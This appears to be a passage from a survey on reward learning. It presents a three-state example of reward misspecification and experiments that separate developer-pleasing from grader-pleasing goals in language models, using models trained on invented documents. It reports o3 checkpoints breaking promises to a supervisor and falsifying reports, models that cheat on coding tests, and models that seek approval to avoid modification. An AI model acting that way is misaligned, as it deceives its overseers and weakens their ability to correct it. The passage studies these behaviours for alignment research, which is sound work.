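Nearly all the upper bounds assume realizability, meaning that r* is in the class. If it isn't, a learner that eliminates inconsistent candidates may eliminate all of them, and even the best candidate may be a poor guide to action. Even when r* is in the class, a learner can settle on a poor candidate if its model of how feedback depends on r* is wrong.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how a small error in the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Their example has three states:

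- The common state has reward 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with only a small probability, say 1%.
- The means has reward −1, and the agent can stay there or move on.
- The end has a large reward, say 100, after which the agent returns to the common state.

An agent that always tries to move takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99 per round, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose a learner gets two of the rewards exactly right but gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying at the means earns 1 per step, while completing rounds earns 101/102, or about 0.99. The agent therefore stays at the means and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

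The error of 2 is large compared with the differences between policies. Individual rewards range from −1 to 100, but the average reward per step can only range from −1 to 0.97, so no policy can lose more than 1.97 per step. If every learned reward is within e of the true one, the resulting policy loses at most 2e per step. An error of 0.1 therefore limits the loss to 0.2, but an error of 2 gives a limit of 4, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the largest possible loss.

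Reducing ε from 2 to 0.1 adds little to a bound that grows only with log(1/ε), but such bounds require a correct model of the feedback. Marklund and colleagues consider a person who compares short clips of behaviour and takes into account what is likely to happen after each clip. The usual method assumes that the person judges only the rewards within the clips. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the reward this method learns for a state equals the state's long-run value, up to a constant.

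In the example, this gives the means a learned reward of 97 and the end a learned reward of 99, both relative to the common state, so the agent stays at the means. A mixture of 98% true reward and 2% long-run value is almost enough to cause the same failure. More comparisons only make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

The example is unusually sensitive because the agent can visit the end only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely. If it could always leave the common state immediately, the learned reward of the means would have to exceed 50 before the agent preferred to stay there. So the size of a small reward error isn't enough to determine whether it is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues don't prove a general theorem about which environments make small errors dangerous.

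### Goals that no ordinary question separates

A learner can also fail to identify the reward when the class has only two members. Suppose a model's goal is either to do what its developers intend or to please its grader. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both goals lead to the same actions, so no number of ordinary demonstrations can supply the one bit needed to tell them apart. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests inverse reinforcement learning as a way to study the objectives of language models, but that method can't separate these two goals from such behaviour alone.

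To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs by training one copy on invented documents in which the grader and the developers prefer opposite things, and a second copy on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies should do what the developers prefer if the model's goal is to satisfy them, and what the grader prefers if its goal is to satisfy the grader. Adding a task reward in the opening two-state example separated candidates in a similar way.

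Simpler methods didn't work as well. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt, some models treated the question as a test. One chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that. Documents about only one party's preferences also failed to reveal the goal, because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. Most tests used coding habits with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four sets of coding tasks, the versions favoured their trained targets over the alternatives in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exceptions came from three of the task sets, where the version trained to please users slightly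 favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this version had learned its goal less firmly, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the work. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

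| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, and a second task, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. On coding habits, the model's preference for the grader also grew on average over 14 sets of tasks, although results were mixed on two of the four main sets. The difference changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

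Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two more models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding habit, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention the kind of cheating these models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more sensitive to graders in general.

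These experiments are good evidence that a well-chosen intervention can distinguish goals that ordinary behaviour doesn't, but they don't show that anyone can recover an open-ended goal. The main o3 experiment compared four possible targets: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Identifying one of four targets takes only two bits of information, yet the experiment used 144 separately trained models. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a target they left out could influence the model more than the grader does, in which case r* would be outside the class.

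The method also does not distinguish two other goals. A model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it only to avoid changes that would interfere with some other goal. In either case, the model follows the grader whenever it believes the grader can affect it. Telling the two goals apart would require a situation in which the model believes no grader can influence it, and more capable models may be harder to convince of that.
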